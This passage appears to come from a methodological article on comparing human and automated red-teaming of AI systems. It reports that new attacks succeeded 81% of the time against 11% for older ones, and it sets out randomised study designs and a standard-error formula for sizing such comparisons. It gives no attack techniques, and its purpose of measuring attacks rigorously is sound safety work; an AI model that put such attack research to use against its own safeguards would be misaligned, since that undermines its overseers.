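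The agency separated development from testing more carefully than most. With the UK AI Security Institute, it developed new attacks on a random subset of tasks and tested them on the others. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. Because the attackers had not practiced on the test tasks, the result is evidence of how well the attacks work on new tasks of the same kind. Shade's results on its own training scenarios apply instead to an attacker who can practice on the exact target.

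### Designing a new comparison

Much of the guesswork in published comparisons comes from letting people choose what to attack and for how long. Organizers can prevent it by giving both sides the same scenarios and the same budget, and by assigning people to scenarios at random. Each person should get the scenarios in a random order, since people learn and tire as they go. The target should stay the same throughout, and the organizers should hide each person's successes from the others until the end.

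To learn whether automation helps people, the organizers should assign the tool at random. Mulla and colleagues could not separate the effect of automation from the skill and persistence of the users who chose it. Random assignment would, on average, spread skill and persistence evenly between the groups. The comparison should then include everyone assigned the tool, even those who never used it, because leaving them out would bring back self-selection.

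The organizers should run an automated attacker several times on every scenario, clearing its memory between runs. Its developers should tune it on separate scenarios and then freeze it. If it is designed to learn across scenarios, one run is a complete pass through all of them, and the organizers need several passes.

The number of scenarios and people determines the precision of the result more than the number of attempts does. For the difference between two human teams, a rough formula is:

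standard error² ≈ d²/S + a²/A + b²/B

- S is the number of scenarios, and d is the standard deviation, across scenarios, of the difference between the teams' success rates.
- A and B are the numbers of people in the two teams.
- a and b are the standard deviations of individual skill within each team.

The invented comparison has 40 scenarios, eight experts and 100 crowd members. If d is 50 percentage points and a and b are both 15, the standard error is 9.6 points. Doubling the crowd would double its attempts to 16,000 but leave the standard error at 9.6. Doubling the scenarios instead would reduce it to 7.9, and doubling both scenarios and experts would reduce it to 6.9.

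For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points, the standard error must be about 7.1 points or less. Under these assumptions, that would take roughly 80 scenarios and 16 experts. The organizers can run a small pilot to better estimate the three standard deviations before they commit to a size.

If the organizers can't afford more experts, they can spread the same work over more scenarios. The eight experts made 1,600 attempts, with two experts on each of 40 scenarios. Putting one expert on each of 80 scenarios would take the same number of attempts and usually give a more precise comparison.
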